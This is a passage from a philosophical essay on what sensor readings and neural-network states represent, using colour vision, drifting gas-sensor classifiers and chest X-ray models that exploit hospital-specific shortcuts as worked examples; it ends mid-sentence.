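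Consider an animal whose colour vision serves to distinguish healthy plants from soil and rocks. Some physically possible surface might match a green leaf perfectly, but the match does no harm if no such surface exists where the animal lives. It also doesn't matter if several types of rock match each other. This may even help, because the animal then has fewer irrelevant differences to deal with. Hatfield concludes that metameric matching need not lose any *pertinent* information.

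A small calculation supports him. Suppose two kinds of leaf and two kinds of rock are equally common and all have different spectra. Identifying a spectrum exactly would take 2 bits. If the two leaves look the same to the eye, and so do the two rocks, the eye obtains 1 bit about the spectrum and 1 bit about whether the surface is a leaf or a rock, which is all the animal needs. If instead each leaf looks the same as one rock and different from the other, the eye still obtains 1 bit about the spectrum, so it does equally well by Barlow's standard, but it obtains 0 bits about whether the surface is a leaf or a rock.

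Both eyes have lost a bit of information about the spectrum, so Barlow is right that matching loses information in Shannon's sense. Hatfield's claim is about whether that loss makes the eye worse at its task, which depends on the task.

Both sides appeal to evolution to find out what the task is. Barlow tested how well different sets of cones could distinguish spectra in which energy rises and falls in regular waves. He found that a fourth type of cone would add little or nothing, because human cones respond to such broad ranges of wavelengths, and offered this as a possible reason why we have three. Hatfield objects that Barlow never shows that distinguishing such spectra would help an animal survive.

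The spacing of human cone sensitivities fits poorly with Barlow's account. Hatfield gives the peaks as 440, 535 and 570 nanometres, but more even spacing would sample the spectrum better. Barlow suggested that the two similar types evolved because the eye can pool their outputs to see finer detail. Timothy Goldsmith thought the spacing had more to do with the limited range of pigments that mutation could produce. If he is right, we can't infer the function of colour vision just from what the existing cones do best.

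Studies of animals in their surroundings offer Hatfield some support. McFarland and Munz studied tropical fish living in water that transmits only a narrow range of wavelengths. A cone tuned to that range is best for seeing dark objects against the water, while one tuned away from it is best for seeing light objects. They concluded that several types of cone, and colour vision itself, probably evolved to increase contrast. But this evidence concerns particular fish. Gerald Jacobs, whose similar view of colour vision Hatfield adopts, also admitted that there was not yet firm evidence that colour vision evolved to distinguish the particular spectra important to each species.

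Hatfield also concludes that a perception of colour represents a class of surfaces that look the same to normal members of the species in natural light. These surfaces may have little in common physically, just as nutrients are varied substances grouped by what they do for an organism. This content is disjunctive, but it allows for error, since an unusual lamp can make a surface look as if it belongs to the wrong class. He does not include what the surfaces are useful for in the content. Even if an animal distinguishes red from green only to find ripe fruit, its perception of red represents a surface colour, not ripe fruit, unless the perception belongs to a system specialised for detecting fruit.

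Suppose, though, that a caterpillar evolves to match the leaves it lives on, and birds that eat caterpillars can no longer see it. The match loses pertinent information, as Hatfield's argument allows. Yet on his definition the caterpillar and the leaf have the same surface colour, because they look the same to normal birds in natural light. The bird therefore sees the caterpillar's colour correctly but still fails to find it, much as Neander's toad correctly represents a lure as worm-like. David Hilbert identifies a surface's colour with the exact proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. On that view, the caterpillar and the leaf differ in colour and the bird fails to see the difference. Hatfield and Hilbert could agree on every measurement of the bird's cones and still disagree about whether the bird sees the caterpillar's colour correctly.

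## Metal-oxide gas sensors: many sources and a trained classifier

The output of a cheap gas sensor depends on many gases, the weather and the sensor's own history, whereas a cone's output depends on two properties of the light that reaches it. Engineers often combine several of these gas sensors into an *electronic nose* and train a classifier to name the substance present. Even if the classifier is right nearly every time, the readings may not represent the substance.

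### What changes the resistance

The output of a metal-oxide sensor is the electrical resistance of a layer of oxide, usually tin dioxide, which a heater keeps at 200 to 500 °C. *Low-Cost Sensor Systems and IoT Technologies for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, a 2025 review, explains how gases change this resistance. Oxygen from the air sticks to the hot oxide and takes electrons from its surface. Tin dioxide needs those electrons to conduct electricity, so its resistance goes up. If a gas such as methane then reacts with the oxygen, electrons return to the oxide and the resistance goes down.

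Many gases besides methane react with the oxygen and lower the resistance, while a gas that takes electrons itself, such as nitrogen dioxide, raises it. Different oxides respond more strongly to different gases, but *Practical Use of Metal Oxide Semiconductor Gas Sensors for Measuring Nitrogen Dioxide* reports that all sensors of this type have significant *cross-sensitivity*, meaning that they respond to gases other than the intended one. Cross-sensitivity can be useful. *A Gas Chromatographic System for the Detection of Ethylene Gas* describes measuring ethylene with a methane sensor, which responds well to both gases because they are similar hydrocarbons.

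Water vapour is harder to tolerate. *Reducing Humidity Response of Gas Sensors for Medical Applications* cites a manufacturer's datasheet in which 100 parts per million of methane produces a response of about 40%, while a rise in humidity from 35% to 100% produces about 80%. Without a correction for humidity, the sensor can't reliably measure less than about 500 parts per million, although safety rules call for detecting 100. Humidity also changes the sensor's sensitivity to other gases. In the ethylene instrument, damp air reduced this sensitivity, so the engineers had to recalibrate the sensor before every measurement. *Correction Model for Metal Oxide Sensor Drift Caused by Ambient Temperature* notes that ambient temperature also affects the output.

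Finally, a sensor's response to the same gas under the same conditions can change gradually and unpredictably, which is called *drift*. In *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) attribute drift mostly to ageing, in which the surface of the oxide reorganises, and to poisoning, in which gases from earlier measurements stay bound to it. A reading can therefore depend on gases the sensor was exposed to last month, so those gases are also sources of the reading.

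### Three years in a sealed chamber

In *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012) studied drift by recording the same 16 sensors, four of each of four models, over 36 months. They exposed the sensors to ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene, one at a time and at many concentrations, and collected 13,910 measurements.

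*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes measurements in which dry air flowed over the sensors for 50 seconds, then air with one of the gases for 100 seconds, then clean air for 200 seconds. Eight numbers summarise each of the 16 sensors' responses, two for its size and six for how it rose and fell, so a classifier receives 128 numbers per measurement. The team also held several sources constant, including the relative humidity of the dry air, which was always 10%, and the heater voltage. The readings in this dataset therefore carry almost no information about humidity, though the same sensors would respond strongly to it in a kitchen.

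The dataset comes in ten chronological batches. Vergara (2012), in *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset*, lists classification rates of 98.9% to 100% for the first nine. These figures come from cross-validation within a batch, which trains a classifier on part of the batch and tests it on the rest, so the training and test measurements come from the same few months. The rates show that the array can distinguish the six gases while the sensors stay roughly the same, but not that a classifier trained in the first month would still work in the thirty-sixth. Vergara and Vembu's team collected the data to study that problem and proposed combining several classifiers to solve it.

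A classifier can also exploit drift if some gases are more common at some times than at others. Fonollosa and colleagues say that the gases went into the chamber in random order, but their proportions varied over time. Only five of the 3,188 measurements from months 3 to 16 are of toluene, so a classifier could learn that readings typical of that period hardly ever come from toluene. The overall effect is small, though. Based on the published counts, knowing a measurement's batch removes only 0.13 of the 2.55 bits of uncertainty about the gas.

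### Naming a gas before its release

Drift caused much more trouble in a dataset that Vergara and others published the following year. *Gas sensor arrays in open sampling settings* contains 18,000 recordings from 72 sensors in a wind tunnel, made over 16 months with ten gases. Each recording lasts 260 seconds, and the gas enters the tunnel after 20. Dennler and colleagues, who include one of the dataset's creators, found the time of each recording in its file name. Each gas had its own blocks of recordings, often weeks apart from those of other gases, instead of alternating with them at random. Because the sensors drifted, their readings indicated the date, and anyone who knew the date could make a good guess at the gas.

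A simple classifier identified the gas correctly in 94.3% of the test recordings, compared with about 10% for guessing. It was trained on the sensors' readings from the first tenth of a second of each recording, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel.

Here the readings have high mutual information with the gas but no causal informativeness about it, because opening a different valve at 20 seconds can't change a reading from the first second. If the ten gases are equally common, identifying the one used in a recording takes 3.3 bits of information. By Fano's inequality, readings that allow 94.3% accuracy must provide at least 2.8 of those bits.

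The usual remedy for drift is to subtract each sensor's first reading from its later ones. Dennler and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy to chance at the start of a recording, but accuracy was clearly above chance again after five seconds, still 15 seconds before the gas entered. The sensors also drifted within a recording, and did so differently in different blocks. Dennler and colleagues suspect that ageing was not the only reason and that the sensors were still recovering from earlier exposures. The previous recording in a block usually used the same gas, so the apparent information about the next gas may have been a trace of the last one.

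For a fairer test, Dennler and colleagues selected three gases from recordings made close together in time, left out the sensor most prone to drift and used a different group of sensors. A classifier trained on the raw readings scored about 75% before the gas arrived and hardly any better afterwards. When the first reading was subtracted, accuracy stayed close to the chance level of 33% until the gas was released, then rose to just over 60%. Scores on the full dataset had been near perfect, but some of the difference may be because these sensors stood to one side of the gas stream. Even so, 18 publications had used the dataset to test gas classifiers without precautions against this problem, and the accuracies they reported are probably too high.

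For the evidence claim, this means that a classifier's accuracy is only as good a guide to content as the test that produced it. Both the training and the test recordings came from the same blocks, so a classifier that responded to the gas and one that responded to the block would have scored about equally well. To separate them, someone has to break the link between gas and block. Dennler and colleagues accordingly recommend presenting gases in random order or, where that isn't feasible, recording several blocks of each gas and testing on different blocks from those used in training. (A model that uses a cue its designers never intended raises further questions, which chest X-rays illustrate better.)

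### Training early and testing late

Recent work mostly follows the advice to separate training and test data in time. *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) presents a new dataset, published because some of the few existing ones were outdated or poorly documented. It covers 62 sensors and three substances over 12 months, along with temperature and humidity. In *LDAC-Net*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the earliest days of these data and tested it on the latest. It beat the best of the other methods they tried by eight points, but its accuracy was still only 70.6% with three substances to choose from.

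Another of their experiments shows why drift is hard to remove. The network standardises each stretch of signal, which removes slow shifts in its level, and then a small component restores some of the information about the level. Without this component, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.2% in a task with 50 nuts, spices, herbs, fruits and vegetables, tested on days that the network hadn't trained on. The level depends on both the drift and the substance, so removing it to get rid of drift also discards information about the substance. The six channels in this task have names such as "CO" and "Alcohol", which come from the manufacturers' calibration, but Zhang and colleagues warn that none of them measures only the gas it is named after.

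Work on the 2012 dataset has become more careful too. Lin and Zhan (2026), in *Sensor-Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation*, complain that earlier studies often reported a single test without checking whether the result was statistically reliable. They trained one model on labelled measurements from early batches and used it to assign probabilities to unlabelled measurements from a later batch. They then trained a second model on those probabilities. Over 30 random divisions of the test data, accuracy rose by up to 18% relative to a model without this step. However, Lin and Zhan used some labels from the later batch to choose one of the method's settings.

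Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, go further and update a network after every measurement without new labels, by treating its own outputs as correct. Their comparison on the 2012 data is hard to interpret because it gives only the best-performing gas for each method. This kind of training can keep the network accurate while the readings for each gas shift slowly, since most of its outputs will still be right. But suppose a sudden fault swapped the readings for ethanol and acetone. The network would classify ethanol as acetone and then train on that classification. Its "acetone" output would soon carry as much information about ethanol as it used to carry about acetone. Most of us would say that the network was now wrong about both gases, but a theory on which an output represents whatever it currently carries information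 about implies that the network is right.

### One sensor in two places

A sensor doesn't have to break for its most informative source to change. Suppose that a reading is the sum of the amounts of two gases and some noise, $R = A + B + N$, with each amount measured from its average. The three vary independently and follow normal distributions, and the noise has a variance of 1. The information that the reading carries about $A$ then depends on how much the reading varies in total and how much it still varies when $A$ is fixed:

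$$I(A;R) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + 1}{\sigma_B^2 + 1}$$

In a factory where $A$ has a variance of 9 and $B$ a variance of 1, this gives

$$I(A;R) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac{11}{2} = 1.23 \text{ bits}, \qquad I(B;R) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac{11}{10} = 0.07 \text{ bits}$$

In a greenhouse where the variances are swapped, an identical sensor's reading carries 0.07 bits about $A$ and 1.23 bits about $B$. These values are also the reading's causal informativeness about each gas, because nothing that affects a gas also affects the reading by another route.

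Giving the source a standard distribution, which worked for the two-mark thermometer, doesn't work here. If someone in the factory varies $B$ with a variance of 9 and leaves $A$ alone, the reading carries only 0.46 bits about $B$, because the natural variation in $A$ masks it. In the greenhouse, the reading carries less information about $A$ than about $B$. We would have to standardise both gases at once, and it is unclear what "the same distribution" would mean for sources as different as methane and humidity. For example, there is no obvious way to decide how many parts per million of methane are equivalent to ten points of humidity.

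There is some reason to say that the reading represents $A$ in the factory and $B$ in the greenhouse. Someone in the greenhouse can learn a fair amount about $B$ from the readings but almost nothing about $A$, and a network trained there could use them to predict $B$. We already accept something similar for real sensors. Nobody would insist that the readings in the ethylene instrument were about methane because the sensor's maker intended it to detect methane.

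However, the engineers gave that sensor a new job along with its new setting. The idea is much less attractive if only the setting changes. If someone moved a methane alarm to a bathroom, where steam from each shower set it off, it would count under this idea as a steam detector that works well, just as the kitchen smoke alarm counted as a detector of burnt toast. It is also unclear which period the variances should cover, since a wet week could make humidity the most informative source for a few days.

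A trained model makes the choice starker. Suppose a model learns in the factory to estimate $A$ from the reading. Its best rule is to multiply the reading by $\tfrac{9}{11}$, which gives an average squared error of 1.64. If it keeps this rule in the greenhouse, its error in estimating $A$ rises to 6.73, whereas ignoring the sensor and always guessing the average of $A$ would give an error of only 1. But multiplying by $\tfrac{9}{11}$ is also the best possible way to estimate $B$ in the greenhouse. So the model fails there if its output still represents $A$, whereas if its content depends on its current surroundings, the move has turned it from an ideal estimator of $A$ into an ideal estimator of $B$.

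It seems better to say that the model still estimates $A$, but badly. The reason is that the engineers trained it by correcting its estimates of $A$. Moving it to the greenhouse doesn't change what its output represents, though retraining it there to estimate $B$ could. This answer applies to the model's output, but not obviously to the sensor's reading. The same reading could go to two models, one trained to estimate $A$ and the other to estimate $B$, and appealing to their training would lead to different answers about what the reading represents.

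### Separating the sources

Adding a second sensor that responds only to $B$, with independent noise of variance 1, makes the problem easier. Subtracting its reading from the first sensor's leaves $A$ plus the noise from both sensors. The difference carries 1.23 bits about $A$ in the factory and 0.29 in the greenhouse, and no information about $B$ in either. So although the first sensor's best source changes with its surroundings, the best source for a later state that computes this difference is $A$ in both places.

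Designing this subtraction requires knowing which sources are present and how strongly each sensor responds to each gas. The subtraction can fail if a source is overlooked. Suppose one sensor reads $A + B + H$, where $H$ is the humidity in suitable units, and another reads $A + 3B + 2H$. If $A$ and $B$ each rise by one unit while $H$ falls by two, neither reading changes. The two mixtures are the chemical counterpart of metamers. If humidity were held constant, as in Vergara and Vembu's chamber, the two readings would be enough to determine $A$ and $B$.

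*Independent component analysis* is a method for recovering the sources from the readings alone, without this knowledge. In its basic form, it assumes that each reading is a weighted sum of the sources, $x = Ms$, where $s$ lists the sources, $x$ lists the readings and the matrix $M$ contains the unknown weights. It then looks for weighted sums of the readings that are statistically independent of each other.

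A small example shows why this can work. Let $A$ and $B$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, depending on separate coin tosses. One could also calculate their sum and difference from the same readings. But if the sum is 2, the difference must be 0, and if the sum is 0, the difference must be 2 or $-2$. The sum and difference are therefore not independent, which rules them out as the original sources.

The method fails if both sources follow normal distributions. The sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variances are also independent, so we cannot tell from the readings whether the sources were $A$ and $B$ or their sum and difference. In 1994, Pierre Comon proved that in the basic, noiseless case, the sources can be recovered if they are independent, at most one of them is normal, there are at least as many sensors as sources, and no source's pattern of effects on the sensors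 is a combination of the others' patterns.

Gas sensors meet these conditions poorly. Cooking releases steam and other gases together, so the sources aren't independent. Sensors of the same model respond to gases in nearly the same proportions, so an array of 16 sensors of only four models provides far fewer than 16 different mixtures. Some designs get more mixtures from each sensor by varying its temperature, as in *Lab Calibrations of MOS Gas Sensors*, a dataset of two calibrations a year apart. But drift changes the weights in $M$, which the method assumes are constant. The readings aren't weighted sums either, since humidity alters how strongly a sensor responds to other gases.

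### Curved mixtures

Once the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, independence is no longer enough to identify the sources, whatever their distributions. Suppose we plot many pairs of values of two independent normal variables with equal variances, which form a round cloud. We then turn every point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged, so the new coordinates are also independent normal variables, though each is a mixture of the old ones. The same construction works for other continuous distributions, because we can stretch each source separately until it is normal, rotate the points in the same way, and then undo the stretching. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the nonlinear problem always has infinitely many solutions of this general kind.

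Further assumptions can rule out the false solutions. One option is to limit how the sources can mix. Another, which Hyvärinen and others developed from 2016 onwards, is to use data from several settings or periods in which the sources behave differently but mix in the same way.

The factory and the greenhouse show how this helps, even in the linear case. In the factory, dividing $A$ by 3 gives it the same variance as $B$. The sum and difference of $A/3$ and $B$ are then independent, so we can't rule them out as the sources from factory data alone. In the greenhouse, $A/3$ has a variance of only $\tfrac19$ and $B$ a variance of 9, so the same sum and difference have a correlation of about $-0.98$. Only $A$ and $B$, apart from changes of scale, are independent in both places. An array can therefore separate the two gases because the surroundings change, even though that change made a single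 reading's content hard to settle.

All these methods assume that the sources don't affect each other. *Causal representation learning* drops this assumption and tries to recover both the sources and the causal relations between them. For example, a room's temperature affects its humidity, so the two aren't independent in ordinary data. Interventions can compensate for this. A heater could set the temperature, and a humidifier with feedback control could set the humidity regardless of the temperature. In 2023, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, barring certain coincidences, two sources can be recovered from a nonlinear mixture using ordinary data plus one dataset per source in which an intervention sets that source. With more than two sources, the proof requires a pair of different interventions on each. The learner doesn't need to be told which source each intervention affected.

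These theorems support part of what the grounding claim needs, which is that the structure revealed by interventions belongs to the world and not to a designer's labels. But they require the sensors to mix the sources in the same way in every dataset. Sensors drift as they age, so a method of this kind could register drift as a change in the gases, unless it treated the sensors' age as another source.

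### What recovery leaves open

Even a perfect separation of linearly mixed sources leaves their order, scale and sign undetermined. The method may return a component that falls as ethanol rises, and we can't tell from the data alone that this component represents ethanol. To find out, someone has to expose the sensors to ethanol and see which component changes. If the mixing is nonlinear, each component may also be an unevenly stretched version of its source, so equal changes in the component needn't correspond to equal changes in concentration.

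The missing name isn't a serious problem for the grounding claim. A toad's cells don't come with labels either, and a component could represent ethanol before anyone found out that it did. The missing scale matters more. A component's value of 4 can't be right or wrong about the amount of ethanol in the room until something relates the component's values to amounts, such as a calibration or an alarm that goes off at 5. The separation can show which source a component follows, but not which of its values would be mistaken.

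Recovering the sources also does not solve the distance problem. Suppose each concentration of ethanol in the room produces exactly one concentration at the sensor's surface. Each is then a stretched version of the other, so they count as the same solution under a theorem that identifies sources only up to stretching. A component that follows ethanol could represent either the vapour in the room or the molecules on the oxide, and more data of the same kind would not settle which.

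Separation also can give contents only to the model's later states. The difference between the two sensors' readings is a plausible candidate for representing $A$, but the first sensor's reading still depends on both gases. If we must name a source for that reading, the best candidate is the total, $A + B$. The reading carries $\tfrac12 \log_2 11 \approx 1.73$ bits about the total in both the factory and the greenhouse, which is more than it carries about either gas in either place. If the total is the source, the reading's content doesn't change with its surroundings, much as a cone's output always matches its photon catch.

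For a real sensor, though, the total combines methane, ethanol, steam and everything else in proportions that depend on how strongly that particular sensor responds to each. These proportions change as the oxide ages. If the content is the total in the original proportions, an old sensor's readings are wrong. If it is the total in whatever proportions the sensor now has, drift never causes an error. Engineers who try to correct for drift assume that something has gone wrong, but they want to restore the classifier's ability to name the gas, and retraining the classifier on the new proportions would do this just as well as returning the sensor to the old ones.

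## A chest X-ray classifier: what the pixels carry and what the model uses

The value of each pixel in a chest X-ray depends on how much radiation passed through one part of the body. Pneumonia fills parts of the lungs with fluid, which shows up as pale patches. The values also depend on the scanner, how the technician positioned the patient and the software that saved the image. A network trained on X-rays can therefore guess the diagnosis from which hospital took the image, just as drift in the wind-tunnel recordings allowed a classifier to guess the gas from the date.

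### Three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well such networks work outside the hospitals that supplied their training images. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The share of X-rays labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images it hadn't trained on.

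The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

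The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the separate hospitals. The pooled score also depends on comparisons between images from different hospitals, which are easy because about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pool came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gets 73% of the pairs right. Another 25% are ties, which count as half, so this rule scores about 0.86. Knowing the hospital removes 0.15 of the 0.48 bits of uncertainty about the pneumonia label.

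A high score on the pooled data doesn't prove that a network has learned to use this. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.862 on that data, even though it couldn't have learned that pneumonia was rarer at NIH. Perhaps Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker, since most were too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

Zech and colleagues found more convincing evidence in a further experiment. They built five sets of images, each with 10,000 patients from NIH, 10,000 from Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the trained network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. With those rates reversed, it scored 0.849 and 0.683. If the networks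 had always tended to give Mount Sinai's patients higher scores, this would have helped in one of the uneven sets and hurt in the other. Performance on the two training hospitals improved in both, so the networks had probably learned which hospital had more pneumonia. How much this hurt their performance elsewhere is less certain, because the Indiana images include only 39 cases of pneumonia.

The team also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

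Another network identified which department within Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a network trained at a single hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

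### Later studies

Newer networks have the same problem as those of 2018. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that identified almost perfectly which of four public collections an X-ray came from, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The paper links these signatures to the poor performance of disease classifiers on collections they weren't trained on. People can't always see such cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images that gave human experts no sign of it.

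Chest drains are a more visible shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or *pneumothorax*, by inserting a tube to let out the trapped air, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain already in place. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier network that scored 0.940 on NIH images with drains and 0.770 on those without. They studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But they had also sorted the images without a collapsed lung by drain, so either every image in a group showed a drain or none did. Detecting drains can't help a model rank images within such a group, so the small gap doesn't show that MedCLIP ignores drains.

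Training can reduce reliance on a known cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a network so that its predictions didn't depend on whether the X-rays passed through the patient front to back or back to front. The network did better than a standard one on images from an outside hospital. This method requires knowing which cue to remove, and the reversed images at Mount Sinai show how easy it is to miss one.

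### Carried, decodable or used

A network relies on information about the hospital only if the pixels carry that information, the network retains it, and it affects the output. The 2018 hospital-naming test shows only that the pixels carry the information, because a separate network did the naming. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates is evidence that the pneumonia networks used it, but doesn't show where they encoded it or how much it affected the output for any particular image.

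The pixels carry causal information about both pneumonia and the hospital. If a patient recovers, the pale patches fade, and if she goes to a different hospital, the background changes. Catching pneumonia doesn't change the metal token, so the token's causal informativeness about pneumonia is zero, even though the two share mutual information in the pooled data. This suggests defining a shortcut as a network's reliance on pixels that correlate with the disease but carry no causal information about it.

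Drains don't fit this definition. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and the drain changes the pixels. If someone intervened to collapse a lung and left the hospital to work as usual, a drain would often appear in a later X-ray, so the pixels that show it carry causal information about the collapsed lung. Yet as Zech and colleagues point out, a network that relies on drains could miss patients in the emergency department who haven't had one inserted. We could exclude the drain by holding treatment fixed, but we would be choosing to do so because the network's purpose is to find untreated patients.

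### Probing the network

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of an existing network. To test whether the network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images carries information about which hospital an image came from, a researcher would freeze its weights, run images from both hospitals through it and record one layer's activity. She would then train the probe to predict the hospital from these records and test it on new patients. Nearly all the pneumonia cases in the original pool came from Mount Sinai, so a probe that detected only signs of pneumonia would still beat guessing. She should therefore use equally many images from each hospital, with the same rate of pneumonia in both.

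If the probe succeeds, a simple classifier can extract information about the hospital from the layer, but the rest of the network may not use that information. The hospital leaves traces across most of the image, and some may survive in the layer without affecting the diagnosis. They might also survive in an untrained network with random weights, so probing one is a useful comparison. If the probe fails, the layer may still carry the information in a more complicated form.

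Pedersen and colleagues attached probes at 17 depths of MedCLIP's image encoder, but trained them to detect disease, not drains. They looked for shortcuts by tracking the probes' confidence from layer to layer. Among images without a collapsed lung, confidence in the later layers was higher when there was a drain, as expected if drains affected the diagnosis. But confidence here means distance from a probability of 0.5, so higher confidence could mean a stronger prediction of disease or of its absence. The drain labels for these images came from another network and were also unreliable. When the team inspected five images, three of those labelled "no drain" had one. A probe trained to detect drains would give more direct evidence of whether the encoder represents them, but not of whether a diagnosis depends on them.

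### Changing the image, then the network

To test whether the network's diagnosis depends on the hospital, a researcher could take a Mount Sinai X-ray and replace everything characteristic of the hospital with its NIH counterpart, leaving the patient's anatomy and any signs of disease unchanged. Suppose the pale patches are three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, and the network combines this evidence perfectly with each hospital's pneumonia rate. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia before looking at the lungs are 0.342 to 0.658, or about 0.52. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1.56, which is a probability of 61%. The same calculation with the NIH rate gives 3.5%, so the network's score would fall by more than 57 percentage points even though the lungs were unchanged.

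Such a fall would show that the network uses information about the hospital. If the researcher swapped only the metal token and the score stayed the same, that would be much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use this information, since the rest of the image could still reveal the hospital. Edits can also mislead if they produce images unlike anything in the training data. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that alters real X-rays while preserving the patient's anatomy. Its results suggest that advanced networks trained to detect several conditions at once may use one condition as a shortcut for another.

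Researchers can test the role of a particular internal state by changing the network's activity. Suppose a probe finds a pattern of activity that separates the hospitals. A researcher could remove that pattern, or replace it with the one typical of the other hospital, and then run the later layers on the result. The same pattern may also carry information about the lungs, so she would have to check that the network can still rank patients within each hospital.

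The 2018 networks allow another check because they learned to detect nine conditions. An enlarged heart was much more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH images (33.7% against 2.5%), but lung nodules were rarer (1.3% against 5.6%). If a state represents the hospital, pushing it towards "Mount Sinai" should tend to raise the scores for pneumonia and an enlarged heart and lower the nodule score. If the state represents pneumonia, there is no obvious reason for the nodule score to fall. This test uses the state's effects on later processing to choose between two interpretations that both predict a higher pneumonia score, but it doesn't define content.

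The fall from 61% to 3.5% doesn't by itself show an error, because a doctor who knew only the patches and the rates at each hospital should lower her estimate by the same amount. An intervention can show that a network uses information about the hospital, but we can't call this a misuse unless we know what the output is supposed to represent.

### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) tries to turn philosophical ideas about representation into tests. She divides a network at a chosen layer. The upstream part converts an input into activity at that layer, and the downstream part converts that activity into an output. A pattern of activity represents a property of the inputs if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

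A probe can help test whether a layer's activity carries information about a property. To test whether the downstream part of the network uses that information, Harding proposes removing it in the form that the downstream part reads, while leaving the activity otherwise unchanged. Misrepresentation occurs when the activity leads the downstream part to treat an input as if it had a property it lacks. For example, if someone stuck an NIH token on a Mount Sinai X-ray, the token might put a layer into its "NIH" state, and the network would then lower the pneumonia score. On these criteria, the network could represent the hospital as well as the disease. Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not strict conditions.

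According to *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about its printer's ink as well as about the streets, but someone navigating with it exploits only the information about the streets. Behaviour is robust if small changes in conditions don't disrupt it. The network from the most lopsided training set still scored 0.641 in Indiana, so it kept some ability to detect pneumonia, and it is unclear how much robustness Yetman's account requires.

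Harding ties representation to a task, whereas Yetman wants it to explain behaviour across many tasks. He also leaves out her requirement that a state could misrepresent. Someone who always holds a good map the wrong way round will get lost as reliably as someone who holds it properly will arrive. A map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who never leaves them. So a map's accuracy alone doesn't explain whether its user succeeds or fails. This seems right, but we still need to say what would make a state inaccurate. Yetman's examples depend on our knowing that the map is supposed to show Toronto's streets.

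In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort ideas of representation into three levels, which they treat as tools for different research projects. At the level of information, an internal state represents anything it reliably depends on. The pneumonia network would represent pneumonia, the hospital and the scanner, and nothing would count as misrepresentation. At the level of usability, the information must be relevant to a goal or in a form the system could read, as a probe might show. A state can then be wrong, but only relative to the goal and the reader the researcher assumes. At the level of use, the state must affect later processing or behaviour, and an error is a state that makes the system act as if something false were true.

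Baker and colleagues note that changing the stimulus can provide evidence of use without intervening on the internal state, as in experiments that offer frogs cardboard worms. If swapping every trace of the hospital in an X-ray leaves the score unchanged, the network probably doesn't use information about the hospital. But one state can have several uses, so evidence that the network uses a state may not establish a single content for that state.

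Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, suggest asking how a response $r$ relates to a feature of interest $s$ and to other features $n$. Three of their four dimensions are ratios of information:

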